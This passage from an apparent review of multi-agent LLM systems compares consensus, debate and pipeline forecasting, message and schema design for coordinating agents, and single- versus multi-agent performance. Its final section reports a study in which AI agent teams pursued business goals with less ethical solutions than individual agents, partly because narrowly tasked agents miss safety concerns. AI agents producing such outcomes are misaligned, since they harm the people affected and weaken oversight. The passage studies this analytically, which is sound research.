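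They also predicted how each arrangement would fail, and count three of their five predictions as successes, which is somewhat generous. They expected consensus to have very low calibration error (events it rated at 70% would happen about 70% of the time), at least relative to the value the agents converged on. Its calibration error was the highest of the five arrangements. They correctly predicted that consensus would be poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

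Two questions illustrate the danger of agreeing too early. Four of the arrangements put the probability that an actress would be nominated between 83% and 87%, but the consensus agents lowered their estimate to 35% through discussion. She was nominated. On a question about the price of oil, the debate gave a 12% probability to an outcome that occurred, while the pipeline gave it 85%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov picked these questions because the arrangements disagreed so much, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

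### Changing only the message

The most direct test of a shared structure would keep the agents, their information and their computation the same and change only the messages or the specification. The October 2026 revision of Ao and colleagues' paper comes close to this in theory by comparing reports that have the same length and accuracy but contain different facts.

In one example, a service center can handle 11 of 12 appointments itself and needs an outside provider for the last one. A specialist can give a yes-or-no report on whether a particular provider is available for an appointment, or on whether any provider is. If the specialist reports that the particular provider is free, the coordinator can complete the plan at once. If the specialist reports only that someone is available, the coordinator knows which record to open but still has to open it to find out who.

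The choice of what to send can greatly affect how many checks the coordinator needs. Suppose two providers must work in the same time slot, and each has one free slot out of 100, numbered 00 to 99. Each provider has a specialist who looks up the free slot and can send the coordinator only one of its digits. If both specialists send the first digit and the digits match, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten more checks to find out whether the providers can work together. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the last, only one slot is possible, and two checks are always enough.

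A schema with a one-digit field would accept both designs. The gain comes from choosing the field's contents with the final decision in mind, and from giving two otherwise identical specialists different instructions. Ao and colleagues also prove that reports chosen to complete as many plans as possible at once can leave remaining cases that take an extreme amount of work to finish. The proofs assume that reports are accurate and that the records don't change in the meantime, but a team of LLM agents can't count on either.

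In the experiments by Chacón Sartori and Heng described earlier, models also did much better when given facts they had lacked. Neither experiment shows that the same facts would work better in named fields than in a clear paragraph, and Fan's results with JSON suggest that fields can sometimes work worse.

The argument for fields is therefore partly indirect. An empty field can prompt a person to supply a fact they would have left out of a paragraph, and a program can check that the field is filled in. The benefit depends on having the right fields, which differ between kinds of work.

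### Better results than a single agent

Better coordination also matters less if one agent could do the job alone. Cemri and colleagues began their study because gains from multi-agent systems on popular benchmarks were often minimal, and the later comparisons discussed under agent roles mostly found the same.

*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) finds that whether more agents help depends on the task, even for the same method. EvoAgent, which generates its own team, made its largest gain on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, but lagged on two sets of mathematics problems and on the HumanEval programming test. A debate method led on HumanEval and on another set of mathematics problems, but not on most other tasks. A developer who tested either method on a single benchmark could easily reach the wrong conclusion about it.

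The paper also describes a workflow that creates helper agents as it runs, with an average of 6.25 helpers across four detailed records. No test turned off this delegation or fixed the number of helpers, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Measuring their contribution would require comparing runs with no helpers, a fixed number and a freely chosen number, all with the same tools and required answer format.

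Results other than accuracy also matter. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, from April 2026, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks set in a consulting firm and a software company. The teams' solutions served the business goal better but were less ethical, even though their models behaved well individually.

How a team divides its work might contribute to this. In the patent example, an agent whose only task is to write the broadest possible claims may never learn that a trial raised a safety concern. A schema could make this worse by passing on only the fields that the next task needs, or better by including a separate field for such concerns. The study compared teams with individuals, not different ways of structuring a team, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.
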